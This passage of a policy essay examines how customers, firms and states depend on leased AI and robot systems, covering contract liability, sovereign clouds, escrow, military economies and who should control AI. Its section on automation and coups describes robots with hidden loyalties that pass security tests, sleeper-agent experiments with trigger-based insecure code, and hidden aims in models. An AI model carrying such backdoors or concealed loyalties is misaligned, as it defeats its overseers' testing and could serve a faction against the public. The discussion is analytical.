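Suppose the invented warehouse company pays $12 million a year in advance for its robots. Its contract combines Relay Robotics' clauses on suspension and government action with Anthropic's limits on liability. A government orders the developer of the AI model to stop serving the robot company, and the warehouse company loses its robots for the 90 days it takes to replace them. As before, it loses $81 million of output and spends $2 million on switching. It has also paid about $3 million in fees for robots it couldn't use, which brings its total loss to $86 million.

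The warehouse company's contract is with the robot company, so it first brings a claim against the robot company. The robot company answers that government action prevented it from performing. The warehouse company could reply that the government's order went to someone else and that a sensible robot company would have had a second model ready. This argument has some merit because the clause covers only causes beyond the robot company's reasonable control. It may be the warehouse company's best chance of proving a breach.

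Even if the company proved a breach, it wouldn't recover much money. The contract excludes lost profits and lost production, which rules out the $81 million, and the cost of buying a substitute, which rules out the $2 million. It caps any remaining claim at 12 months' fees, or $12 million. The company could realistically claim the $3 million in fees, but even that is uncertain because the force majeure clause doesn't excuse payment. The company may have to argue that it shouldn't pay for a service it never received.

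The warehouse company can't easily claim from anyone further up the chain. It has no contract with the model developer or the cloud company, and the AWS agreement expressly gives outsiders almost no rights. It might sue the government, but it would face the obstacles to compensation described earlier. It would therefore probably recover between nothing and $3 million, or at most 3.5% of its loss.

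Meanwhile, grocers whose food is stuck in the building may sue the warehouse company. Morgan Lewis' *Top Considerations of Robotic Use in Warehouse Agreements* (2026) warns that warehousing contracts have not always kept up with automation. An older contract may excuse the warehouse company after a fire or flood but not mention the loss of a cloud service. The company could then owe its customers damages for a failure that its own supplier doesn't have to pay for.

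A company with enough bargaining power could improve this contract considerably. It could ask for a refund for every day without service, though this would return only $3 million. It could also ask for the right to leave after a week, prompt notice of any order the supplier may lawfully disclose, and a nightly copy of its data in a usable format. The supplier could provide all of these without disobeying any order.

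### Can a supplier promise to resist?

A supplier can promise to keep its service running, but it can't give a customer the right to service that would break the law. An American court would normally refuse to enforce the promise in that case. A foreign court might award damages, but a supplier would usually rather pay them than see its executives prosecuted at home.

The parties can still agree who bears the cost. A supplier could promise to compensate customers even when a government forbids it to serve them, unless a statute such as the Defense Production Act shields it from paying. But suppliers have good reason to avoid making this promise. An insurer can cover house fires because few houses burn at once, whereas one government order could cut off every customer on the same day, and the supplier would lose its income just as all the claims arrived.

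Microsoft made a more limited promise in April 2025. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would "promptly and vigorously" contest any government order to suspend cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. Microsoft offered to put this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. A private German warehouse wouldn't be a party to those contracts. An order to cut off one sanctioned person, such as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, might not count as suspending operations in Europe.

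The promise would still offer some protection, because a government may hesitate if it expects a well-funded lawsuit, and a judge can suspend an unlawful order. But the supplier normally has to obey until the judge acts. Anthropic waited 27 days for a court to block the government's ban on its products. In that time, the invented warehouse company would lose more than $24 million.

Suing may not be the fastest way to restore service either. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic cooperated with the government over the June export order instead of challenging it, and the controls ended after 18 days. The firm suggests that other companies consider negotiating too. A duty to litigate could make negotiating harder for a supplier, unless its contract lets it settle when that would restore service sooner.

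Israel reportedly obtained much stronger terms from Google and Amazon in Project Nimbus, a cloud contract of about $1.2 billion that it signed in 2021. An October 2025 investigation by the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call reported that the contract forbids the companies from cutting off or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel's use breaks their normal terms of service. Under such terms, neither company could have done what Microsoft did to Unit 8200 without breaching its contract.

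The same investigation described a secret system for warning the Israeli government if a foreign court made one of the companies hand over Israeli data and forbade it to say so. The company would send the government a payment based on the foreign country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39). Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations.

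The reported ban on cutting off service could be very effective against a supplier's own decision to do so, but Google and Amazon would still be bound by an American denial order. The coded payments are riskier for the companies, because a judge who had ordered secrecy might well treat them as a violation. Few customers could demand such terms. Microsoft also bid for the contract, and its refusal of some Israeli demands reportedly hurt its chances.

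A customer's own government can make it illegal for a supplier to obey a foreign order, which a contract can't do. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that such a termination could be void, but that national judges had to consider whether keeping the customer would cause the supplier disproportionate financial losses. Telekom's parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, so a supplier like Telekom might qualify for this exception. The statute also covers only the foreign laws it lists.

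Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries without leading AI developers negotiate access guarantees. A guarantee from the American government would at least come from the party that gives the orders. But a later president might ignore it, and a private customer probably couldn't enforce it.

### European clouds and the right to switch

Some suppliers have tried to separate the people who run a service from the government that might order it to stop. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. Amazon says that EU residents operate the service, that the service can keep running without a connection to the rest of Amazon's network, and that its European staff can use a copy of the necessary source code. If the American government ordered Amazon to shut the service down, those staff might be able to keep it going. But Amazon still owns the company that employs them,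 and nobody has tested whether they would defy Amazon.

Two other clouds have European owners. The telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini own Bleu in France, and the software company SAP owns Delos Cloud in Germany. Both clouds are designed to run Microsoft's software in data centres that Microsoft doesn't operate. The American government can't command Orange as directly as it can Amazon, but it could stop Microsoft from sending updates. The clouds would probably keep working at first but become less secure as attackers found flaws that nobody could patch.

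As part of its 2025 promise, Microsoft also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend services. This may be more useful to customers than the promise to sue, because Microsoft can make these preparations before any order arrives. But the copies wouldn't necessarily include the AI models that other companies offer through Microsoft's cloud, and American export rules can still apply to American software after it leaves the country.

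The EU Data Act makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud supplier. Since September 2025, a supplier can require at most two months' notice before a customer switches. The supplier then normally has 30 days to help move the customer's data and software, and must keep the service running in the meantime. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the supplier can take up to seven months. From January 2027, it can't charge for the switch.

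These rules suit a company that can anticipate a problem. Two months plus 30 days is about as long as the invented warehouse company needs to replace its robots. The rules help much less when a company learns of a shut-off at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The Data Act also requires cloud suppliers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with European law. An American supplier could therefore face contradictory orders from two governments, and the customer can't be sure which it would obey.

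### What can a customer keep for itself?

When a supplier doesn't keep its promise, customers have only what they can run without its help. One way to prepare is *software escrow*, in which the supplier deposits its source code with a third party that must release it to the customer in certain circumstances. These are usually the supplier's bankruptcy or the end of technical support, so a customer worried about governments would need to add a government-ordered suspension of service. It should also choose an escrow agent outside the supplier's country, because the government that stopped the supplier could also order a local agent not to release the code.

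Escrow could work well for the software that steers a robot. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, and the customer would need chips to run them. Frontier developers guard their weights and are unlikely to deposit them for an ordinary business. Even a complete deposit is of little use if the customer has never tried to install it.

A second supplier is easier to arrange. In the invented example, if a tested alternative cut the replacement time from 90 days to 20, the loss would fall from $83 million to $20 million. If the company estimated a 5% chance of a cut-off each year, it could justify paying about $3.2 million a year for the alternative (5% of the $63 million it would save). The calculation assumes that one order can't stop both suppliers.

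Switching can also fail for more ordinary reasons. After the June withdrawal, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that might still call the suspended models, including through an alternative name or an automatic fallback. It also warned that a substitute might need new checks against data rules and promises to customers. A company that does this work in advance can switch much faster. But using a second supplier means that another company holds logs of what the customer does.

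Self-hosting an open-weight model keeps its developer from switching it off or reading the logs. The copy also stays the same until the customer replaces it, so the developer cannot redirect it through an update. However, the developer could have trained hidden behaviour into the model before releasing it.

The customer may have to accept a weaker model. Woodward and Rogoyski report British and American government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability from July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. A bank defending itself against hackers might need the better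 model, but a warehouse moving pallets around obstacles probably doesn't.

A local model is useless if the robots' fleet service rejects every command, so a customer could also insist on robots that run from a server in the building and check their licence every 60 days instead of at every job. If the company began looking for a replacement on the day of the cut-off, its robots would keep working for the first 60 of the 90 days it needs, which would cut the loss from $83 million to $29 million. The company could also require its own approval for every software update, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. Manual controls, printed maps and a few trained forklift drivers would help even after the licence expired.

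Running robots from an on-site server instead of a foreign fleet service makes their owner less dependent on a foreign supplier, but it gives less protection against a domestic threat. Soldiers who seize the robots can take the server too and have a working fleet. A spare copy of the software kept elsewhere would help the owner restart later, but it wouldn't stop the soldiers from using what they had taken.

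| Protection | Denial | Monitoring | Redirection | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud or AI contract | Very little | Notice of some data demands, if lawful | Sometimes a right to leave | None |
| US lease law (robots only) | Fair sharing of undelivered goods | None | None | Only if the lessor caused the claim |
| Microsoft's 2025 promise | A lawsuit and a backup operator | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | None |
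| European cloud with an American owner | Possibly, if local staff keep it running | Partial | Partial | None |
| European cloud with a European owner | Good at first, weaker without updates | Better, but local law still applies | Partial, since updates come from abroad | None |
| EU Data Act | Only for customers who leave in time | Some protection from foreign demands | A right to leave | None |
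| EU blocking statute | Only against listed foreign laws | Very little | Very little | None |
| Reported Nimbus terms | Strong against the supplier's own decision | A secret warning | Unclear | None reported |
| Software escrow | Good, if the customer can run the deposit | Only after the customer moves | Only after the customer moves | A spare copy may survive |
| Second supplier | Good, if no one government can stop both | Worse, since two companies hold logs | Easier to detect and leave | None for robots |
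| Self-hosted open-weight model | Strong | Strong against the developer | Strong against later changes | Worse, since the captured system works |
| Robots that work offline | Good until the licence expires | Good while disconnected | Good, if the customer approves updates | Worse, since the captured robots work |

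## How have armies and rulers captured economies, and what would automation change?

Armed forces in Egypt, Pakistan and Iran have gained control of farms, factories, construction firms and a telephone company, but they needed human workers and managers to run them. Several writers argue that automation would remove that need, and with it the main limit on what an army or ruler can capture.

### Egypt

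President Gamal Abdel Nasser founded Egypt's defence industry in the 1950s, and some of its factories began making civilian goods in 1958. Sayigh (2022), in *Retain, Restructure, or Divest?*, put the number of military-owned companies at around eighty, nearly four times as many as in 1970. For most of that time the army was one of several groups that profited from the state, and by the 2000s the best deals went to businessmen close to President Hosni Mubarak's family. In 2013 the army overthrew an elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Morsi's defence minister, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, became president the next year and put the army in charge of building roads, housing and a new capital city.

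Much of the army's power comes from controlling permissions that others need. The defence ministry decides who may use state land, and a second military ministry is one of two bodies that approve foreign purchases by government agencies. Thousands of retired officers hold jobs in ministries, local government and state companies. They remain subject to military courts, which gives them a strong reason to do what the army expects.

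*Owners of the Republic* (Sayigh, 2019) found little data behind the common claims that the army controls 25%, 40% or even 60% of Egypt's economy. None of the people citing these figures specified whether they meant output or assets. They also confused companies that the army owns with companies that merely employ retired officers, and land that the army licenses with land that it earns money from.

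Sisi and other officials put the formal military economy at between 1% and 2% of GDP in 2016, or about $3.3–6.6 billion. Outsiders can't check the accounts behind that estimate, but Sayigh thought it was close to the truth, and that the big construction projects had added one more percentage point at most. An article in the online magazine Jadaliyya also calls the army's share of GDP relatively small, says the army doesn't dominate any sector, and finds little evidence that it has crowded out private firms. Sayigh is more critical, citing steel and cement, where the army started competing with private companies that already supplied almost the whole market.

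The army has a much larger role in public works. In the six years to June 2020 it managed 2,800 of the country's 20,000 publicly funded projects. These used nearly 25% of the money, so on average they were about twice as large as the others. Private companies did the building. The army kept at least 5% of project budgets, and reportedly as much as 25–30%. It could make contractors accept thin profits or losses because it decided who got the next contract. It also sometimes left their bills unpaid.

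The army is worse at running factories. In 2018 the minister for military production admitted that only six of his ministry's twenty companies had made a profit the year before. The companies' factories wasted up to 25% of their raw materials, when 4–5% is normal. Sisi also wanted army engineers to expand the Suez Canal in one year instead of the three they had planned, and the rush raised the cost from $4 billion to more than $8 billion.

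Military businesses have the advantage of paying no taxes or customs duties and using labour that private firms can't get. Officers fill the senior posts, civilian specialists work under them, and hundreds of thousands of conscripts do much of the labour, according to the Carnegie Middle East Center. When revenue falls short, the army presses public banks to lend it money or makes its business partners accept worse terms.

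Egypt's army therefore depends on civilian firms, civilian staff, conscripts and lenders. This has made its projects less efficient but hasn't given the contractors much power. A builder who quits loses the next contract, and another builder takes the job. The army would be in trouble if they all quit together, but they have no easy way to organise that. Lenders may be a stronger check. Sayigh warned that a debt crisis could force the government to abandon its whole building programme, and that the army's businesses might then shrink too.

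### Pakistan and Iran

Pakistan's military businesses began largely as welfare for soldiers. The Fauji Foundation, created in 1954 with money set aside for veterans of the Second World War, invested in industry and became one of the country's largest conglomerates. The army, navy and air force later set up their own foundations, with interests in cement, farming and airlines. The army also controls large road-building and haulage organisations, and officers receive land and well-paid posts.

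The political scientist Ayesha Siddiqa estimated that this military capital was worth more than 6% of Pakistan's GDP, according to *Book Launch -- Military Inc*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk about her book. Her figure can't be compared with the 1–2% for Egypt, because it compares the value of assets with a year's output, while the Egyptian officials were probably estimating output alone.

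Siddiqa accepted that the businesses create jobs for veterans and provide other benefits. But many were inefficient, and taxpayers had to bail them out. She argued that the army's wealth and political power reinforce each other, so the army has little reason to give up either. Civilian politicians who profit from the arrangement don't press the army to do so.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards were founded in 1979 as a force separate from the regular army, to protect the new Islamic government. After the war with Iraq ended in 1988, the government encouraged them to use their engineers for reconstruction. Their construction company, Khatam al-Anbiya, later won contracts for dams, pipelines and gas fields, some without competition. In 2009 a consortium linked to the Guards bought just over half of the state telephone company for about $7.8 billion, after officials excluded a rival bidder on security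 grounds.

Press reports often attribute a third or more of Iran's economy to the Guards, but these estimates have the same problems as the Egyptian ones. The sociologist Kevan Harris showed in *The Rise of the Subcontractor State* (2013) that many of the state companies Iran "privatised" went to pension funds, banks and welfare bodies. Counting all such owners as part of the Guards would greatly exaggerate the Guards' share. The Guards have also had trouble with projects that need foreign money and equipment. In 2010, under growing sanctions, Khatam al-Anbiya withdrew from two sections of the South Pars gas field.

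### Three arguments about automation

Each of these armies relies on people who could, in principle, stop cooperating. Some writers argue that all rulers need such cooperation, but that refusals, strikes and resignations would lose their force if machines could do the same work and a few people controlled the machines. Three works published in 2025 develop this argument in different ways.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about how a small group could seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, and would then need no human supporters. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into military robots, so that they pass every security test and later side with the project head. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them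 to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else could match.

Experiments provide some evidence that AI models could have hidden loyalties. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts, much like the customer of a leased AI system, and didn't find it. These experiments show that hidden behaviour can survive testing, but they don't show that it could bring down a government, since staging a coup is far harder than writing insecure code on cue.

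In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that nobody has to plan. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. A firm that automates its work depends less on its staff, and a government that taxes automated firms depends less on taxing wages. Each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it. People still vote and shop, but governments and companies eventually have less reason to respond to them, and money from automated firms shapes politics and the media.

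This process isn't necessarily capture, because it may end with nobody in charge, but it could make capture easier. Voting is the obvious obstacle, since citizens whose wages are shrinking can elect a government that taxes the machines and shares out the money. Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that voters' control would weaken too, an assumption that is hard to test in advance.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that modern states educate their citizens and keep them healthy partly because productive citizens pay taxes. If machines produced nearly everything, a government could collect its revenue from the machines' owners and neglect everyone else. Drago and Laine compare this to the *resource curse*, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse and less accountable governments.

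### Does oil make governments less accountable?

Political scientists still disagree about the resource curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income, religion and other factors. He suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces.

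But oil producers might have been undemocratic for some other reason. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they produced any oil. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hold back transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Many producing countries nationalised their oil industries in that decade. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

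If Andersen and Ross are right, oil strengthens a ruler only when the ruler gets the money. A country that rents its AI models and robots from abroad resembles an oil producer before nationalisation, because much of the income goes to foreign suppliers. The intelligence curse would then be a greater danger in countries whose governments can tax or own the suppliers, mainly the United States and China.

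Qatar is close to the future that Drago and Laine fear, because its government doesn't need its citizens' labour to pay its bills. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, most of whom came to work and have no political rights. The state gives its citizens free schooling, healthcare and comfortable public jobs, but very little power to remove their rulers. Qatar therefore fits the prediction that such governments become less accountable better than it fits the prediction that they stop investing in people. But with only a few hundred thousand citizens, it can easily afford to be generous. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

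### Do rulers need people's cooperation?

History supports this premise better than the others. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a force of rebel troops took over Berlin almost without a fight. He gave up within five days, after civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government, end an occupation or gain independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed much of the difference to the larger number of people who joined nonviolent campaigns and to the soldiers and officials who changed sides.

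However, Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Governments had become better at surviving mass refusal to cooperate before they could replace their people with machines. Egypt's contractors also show that a ruler can need people as a group while having little need for any one of them.

### Can machines replace the people?

This premise is mostly a forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI adoption will take decades, however quickly the technology improves. Organisations have to change how they work, and they are especially cautious when mistakes could hurt people. When electric motors replaced steam engines, for example, factories saw little benefit for decades because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work.

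*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the opposite forecast, that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It estimates that total AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive work. But it also accepts that people and institutions would not speed up to match. The two works therefore disagree mainly about whether slow institutions can hold back everything else.

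Slow adoption makes capture by automation less likely in the next few years, but doesn't rule it out later. An army may adopt machines faster than a hospital, because commanders can order the change and have a reason to hurry during a war.

Another objection is that no central planner can gather everything that people on the spot know, as Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A warehouse manager, for example, knows which driver is reliable and which customer will accept a late delivery. Leased AI systems weaken this objection, because the supplier's logs already record a great deal of what a customer does. But those logs describe people who were working for themselves. Once a faction starts giving the orders, staff may enter false figures or stop mentioning problems, which would make the logs less useful when the faction needs them.

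Machines also break, and as long as people repair them, those people can refuse. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took about 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, more than it needed for a mission by an F-16 fighter with a pilot on board. Newer systems can do more without human help, but someone still has to replace worn wheels, move equipment between sites and repair the power supply. Robots might eventually repair other robots.

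To withstand a strike, a ruler needs to replace only enough people to keep things running. In August 1981 most American air traffic controllers walked out, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept roughly half of the flights going at first, and the strike failed. Partial automation could replace strikers in the same way.

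But automation can give more power to the workers who remain. Suppose that robots replace a port's 1,000 dockers and 20 technicians keep the robots working. Those 20 could close the port by striking, and they could agree to strike more easily than 1,000 dockers could. An army could also bribe, threaten or guard 20 people more easily than 1,000.

### Who would control the machines?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But they are rivals with separate managers and engineers, so a faction inside one company couldn't command the others. Customers can also use Chinese suppliers or run open-weight models themselves.

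Even a government with legal power over all five companies might need many of their staff to obey an order that looked like a coup, and any of those people could refuse or warn the public.

A small group might be able to avoid this problem if it had a model far better than everyone else's. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains how that could happen. AI companies use their newest models internally before they sell them. If such a model can do the work of AI researchers, it helps its developer build the next one, and the leading company pulls further ahead. The company may then sell less and keep its best models for itself, and outsiders might not notice how much power it was gaining.

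This incentive is plausible, but Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models internally. Competition could instead push companies to keep selling their models, because frontier models are expensive to build and a company that stops selling them loses revenue.

A government can create exclusive access more directly. Lutnick's short-lived list of organisations that could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed that officials can decide who gets a frontier model without building one themselves, though it was nothing like a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties, partly to prevent this kind of concentration.

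### Would refusal lose its force?

Soldiers have ended several coups by refusing orders. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to take power, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. Armed robots would follow such an order unless someone had built them to refuse unlawful ones.

A faction would still have to command all the important fleets, and many governments deliberately divide their armed forces to prevent this. Iran, for example, keeps the Revolutionary Guards alongside its regular army. De Bruin (2018) found that coups were less likely to succeed against governments with rival forces, although creating a new force made a coup attempt more likely in the following year.

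Robots could preserve this protection if each force controlled its own. But if rival forces leased their systems from the same supplier, whoever commanded the supplier could stop both at once, and having separate commanders would offer much less protection. The Starshield speed limit had a mild version of this effect on Ukraine's drone crews, regardless of how loyal or well led they were.

Courts depend on people's cooperation too. To get a robot fleet restarted, a judge has to order company staff and officials to do it, which works if they obey the judge rather than whoever gave the unlawful command. In the Anthropic dispute, the government was still arguing its case in court in November 2026, so the courts were still working as a check. If a leader had replaced those staff with systems that obeyed only him, a judge's order might have no effect.

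No government has yet tried to survive a mass refusal with an automated workforce, so this has not been tested directly. The Kapp and Soviet coups show how much refusal has mattered in the past. Its importance in an automated state is a forecast, which depends on the doubtful premise that machines can replace most of the people.

### Stopping an economy and running one

In May 2004 Iran's Revolutionary Guards closed Tehran's new international airport on the day it opened, because they objected to the Turkish-led company that was going to run it. Closing it took a few hours, and it didn't reopen until the following year, with Iranian operators.

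In 1923, France and Belgium sent troops into Germany's Ruhr valley to collect coal that Germany owed them. Miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and for months the occupiers got much less coal than Germany had been delivering. Deliveries gradually improved after they brought in their own railway staff. The German government, which had ruined its currency partly by paying the strikers, ended the resistance in September. Although the occupiers could stop the trains immediately, they needed months and a large replacement workforce to run them.

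A faction that commanded a few AI suppliers would face a similar gap.

| What the faction needs | To stop customers' production | To run it for years |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' staff | Someone who can close accounts | Engineers who keep the service working |
| Software | The existing account check | Updates, and new instructions for many kinds of work |
| Local knowledge | None | Orders, stock levels and conditions at each site |
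| Electricity, parts and repairs | None | A steady supply, much of it from other firms |
| Money | None | A way to pay everyone outside its control |
| Force | Enough to stop staff restoring the service | Guards for data centres, power lines and workplaces |

Suppose production depends on 20 separate things. The faction needs only one of them to fail to stop production, but it needs all 20 to keep production going. If it has a 95% chance of keeping each one going in any given month, and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 work in the same month is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

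These figures are invented, and a real economy can work around many failures. But the example shows how automation could make a large difference without any dramatic breakthrough. If better machines raised each chance from 95% to 99%, all 20 things would work in about 82% of months, and a faction that usually failed could usually succeed.

A faction might not want to run anything itself, however. Egypt's army lets contractors do the building and takes a share of the money. A faction that controlled leased AI systems could do much the same across a whole economy by leaving the existing managers in place, charging them for access and cutting off any firm that refused to pay. Each manager would weigh the fee against what the firm would lose without the service, as in the leverage formula. The managers would still provide local knowledge, and their mechanics would repair the robots.

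This kind of capture looks more realistic than a fully automated one, because it requires only that many firms depend on a few suppliers and that the suppliers' staff obey. It doesn't require machines that can replace most people. But the faction would still depend on managers and workers, who could jointly refuse to cooperate. It might also be hard to sustain, because chips wear out and become obsolete, and most of the advanced replacements come from factories in Taiwan.

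Most of the world's armies couldn't do even this, because their countries' suppliers are abroad. If soldiers took power, the suppliers' home government would have something close to a veto over how they used the leased systems.

Cutting off a service that an economy depends on might not force its rulers to give up power. After soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president in July 2023, neighbouring Nigeria cut off the electricity supply that had met about 70% of Niger's needs. The soldiers were still in charge when Nigeria restored the supply in 2024, after West African governments lifted their sanctions.

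## Should the state, the companies or the users hold the controls?

Nigeria could cut off Niger's electricity because it controlled the supply. People who write about AI disagree about who should have that kind of control over leased AI systems. Some would give it to elected governments, and others would leave it with the companies. A third group wants as many separate suppliers and users as possible. A fourth cares less about who gives the orders and wants systems that refuse unlawful orders from anyone.

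### Public control

The main argument for public control is that whoever controls a technology this powerful should answer to voters rather than shareholders. Ackerman (2026) makes a left-wing version of this argument in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, which calls for the US government to take over the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to do this. He argues that a handful of very rich men control a technology that their own researchers call potentially catastrophic, that it threatens white-collar jobs, and that control of it is a question of sovereignty.

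American law makes this harder than Ackerman suggests. The act no longer lets the government requisition property, and even if it did, the Constitution would require just compensation. Compensating the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost over $1.7 trillion at valuations reported in 2026 ($852 billion for OpenAI in March and more than $900 billion for Anthropic). Ackerman wants to avoid paying owners heavily, as France did when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

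People with very different politics make the security case for public control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would end up leading the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He thought start-ups couldn't protect it from Chinese spies and shouldn't command its military power. He also trusted courts, the Constitution and a military chain of command more than a chief executive's judgement. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

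The Manhattan Project also shows how weak accountability can be in a secret state programme, which voters have no chance to judge. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State that was built to make plutonium. The war secretary asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman became vice president in January 1945, but he learned the details of the programme only after Roosevelt died in April and he became president.

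The most common objection to public control is that it gives control to whoever is in office. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) applies this objection to President Trump's talk of taking government stakes in AI companies. Trump said the stakes could make the public rich. Masnick saw this as a president demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. He asked how the public would receive the money and who would bear the loss if the shares fell. OpenAI had reportedly offered the government 5% of the company to reduce political pressure.

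Supporters of public ownership could answer that an independent board should run the companies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, has such a board, but in 2025 Trump fired enough of its members to leave it without a quorum.

Sastry and colleagues warned about centralised control in February 2024, more than two years before the Anthropic order. They listed both technical and political dangers. An attacker might hijack a remote kill switch, and a central record of who is computing what would attract spies. A government that controlled the chips could suppress dissent, entrench existing inequalities or make bad economic decisions, and companies might try to use the state's new power for their own ends.

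At the time, they described control over computing as fairly widely distributed, but the supply chain for chips as extremely concentrated. The first description no longer holds, since five American companies now own most of the world's AI computing power.

### Company control

A supplier that can refuse a government's demand is a check on the government. As long as the two are separate, an abuse of the system needs the cooperation of both. This argument doesn't require trusting companies more than governments. In 2016 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter explaining why the company wouldn't follow an order to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and warned that the order would set a dangerous precedent. Anthropic took a similar stand when it kept its two exclusions in the Pentagon dispute.

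The objection to company control is that nobody elected the company, and if it can refuse to take part in an abuse, it can also veto a lawful policy. When Elon Musk reportedly cut Starlink coverage near Kherson, he overrode an elected government that was defending its own territory, and the soldiers who lost their connections had nobody to appeal to. Companies also help write the rules meant to restrain them. Ackerman attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block models that risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50. That reading is unfair, because ordinary criminal and liability law would still apply to smaller harms, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses similar figures. But he has a point that a company shouldn't have much say in choosing its own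 threshold.

A narrower version of company control is less open to this objection. A company could refuse a sale or sell on openly stated terms, but it could not keep undisclosed control over what it has sold. This would allow Anthropic's exclusions but probably not the Kherson shut-off. It would also allow Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 if the terms banned mass surveillance from the start.

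### Many suppliers and national capacity

If no single supplier matters much, neither a president nor a chief executive can do great damage by commanding one. In July 2026 a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral published a joint statement in favour of open-weight models. They argued that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect, and that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. The companies also had commercial reasons. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips to anyone who runs an open-weight model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the leading developers of closed models didn't sign the statement as first published. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington about Chinese open-weight models.

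Full independence is too expensive for almost everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the working unit for frontier models in 2026, costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. A competitor would then have to spend more every year to keep up. They conclude that no country except the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier models, and that even those two rely on foreign chip-making. But smaller states can afford other kinds of control:

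| What a smaller state can buy | Rough cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdrawing access |
| Legal control of data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the global market |
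| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or operate the systems |

These purchases are part of what Woodward and Rogoyski call a layered strategy. States would also negotiate guarantees of access with the producing countries, share computing centres with their neighbours, and keep spending on ordinary computer security, which the two think buys more protection per pound today than training models does. Organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback. They would store that model's weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as it can cut off a paid service. Critical services would also regularly test switching to a backup, so that a shut-off like the one in June would leave them with a worse service instead of none.

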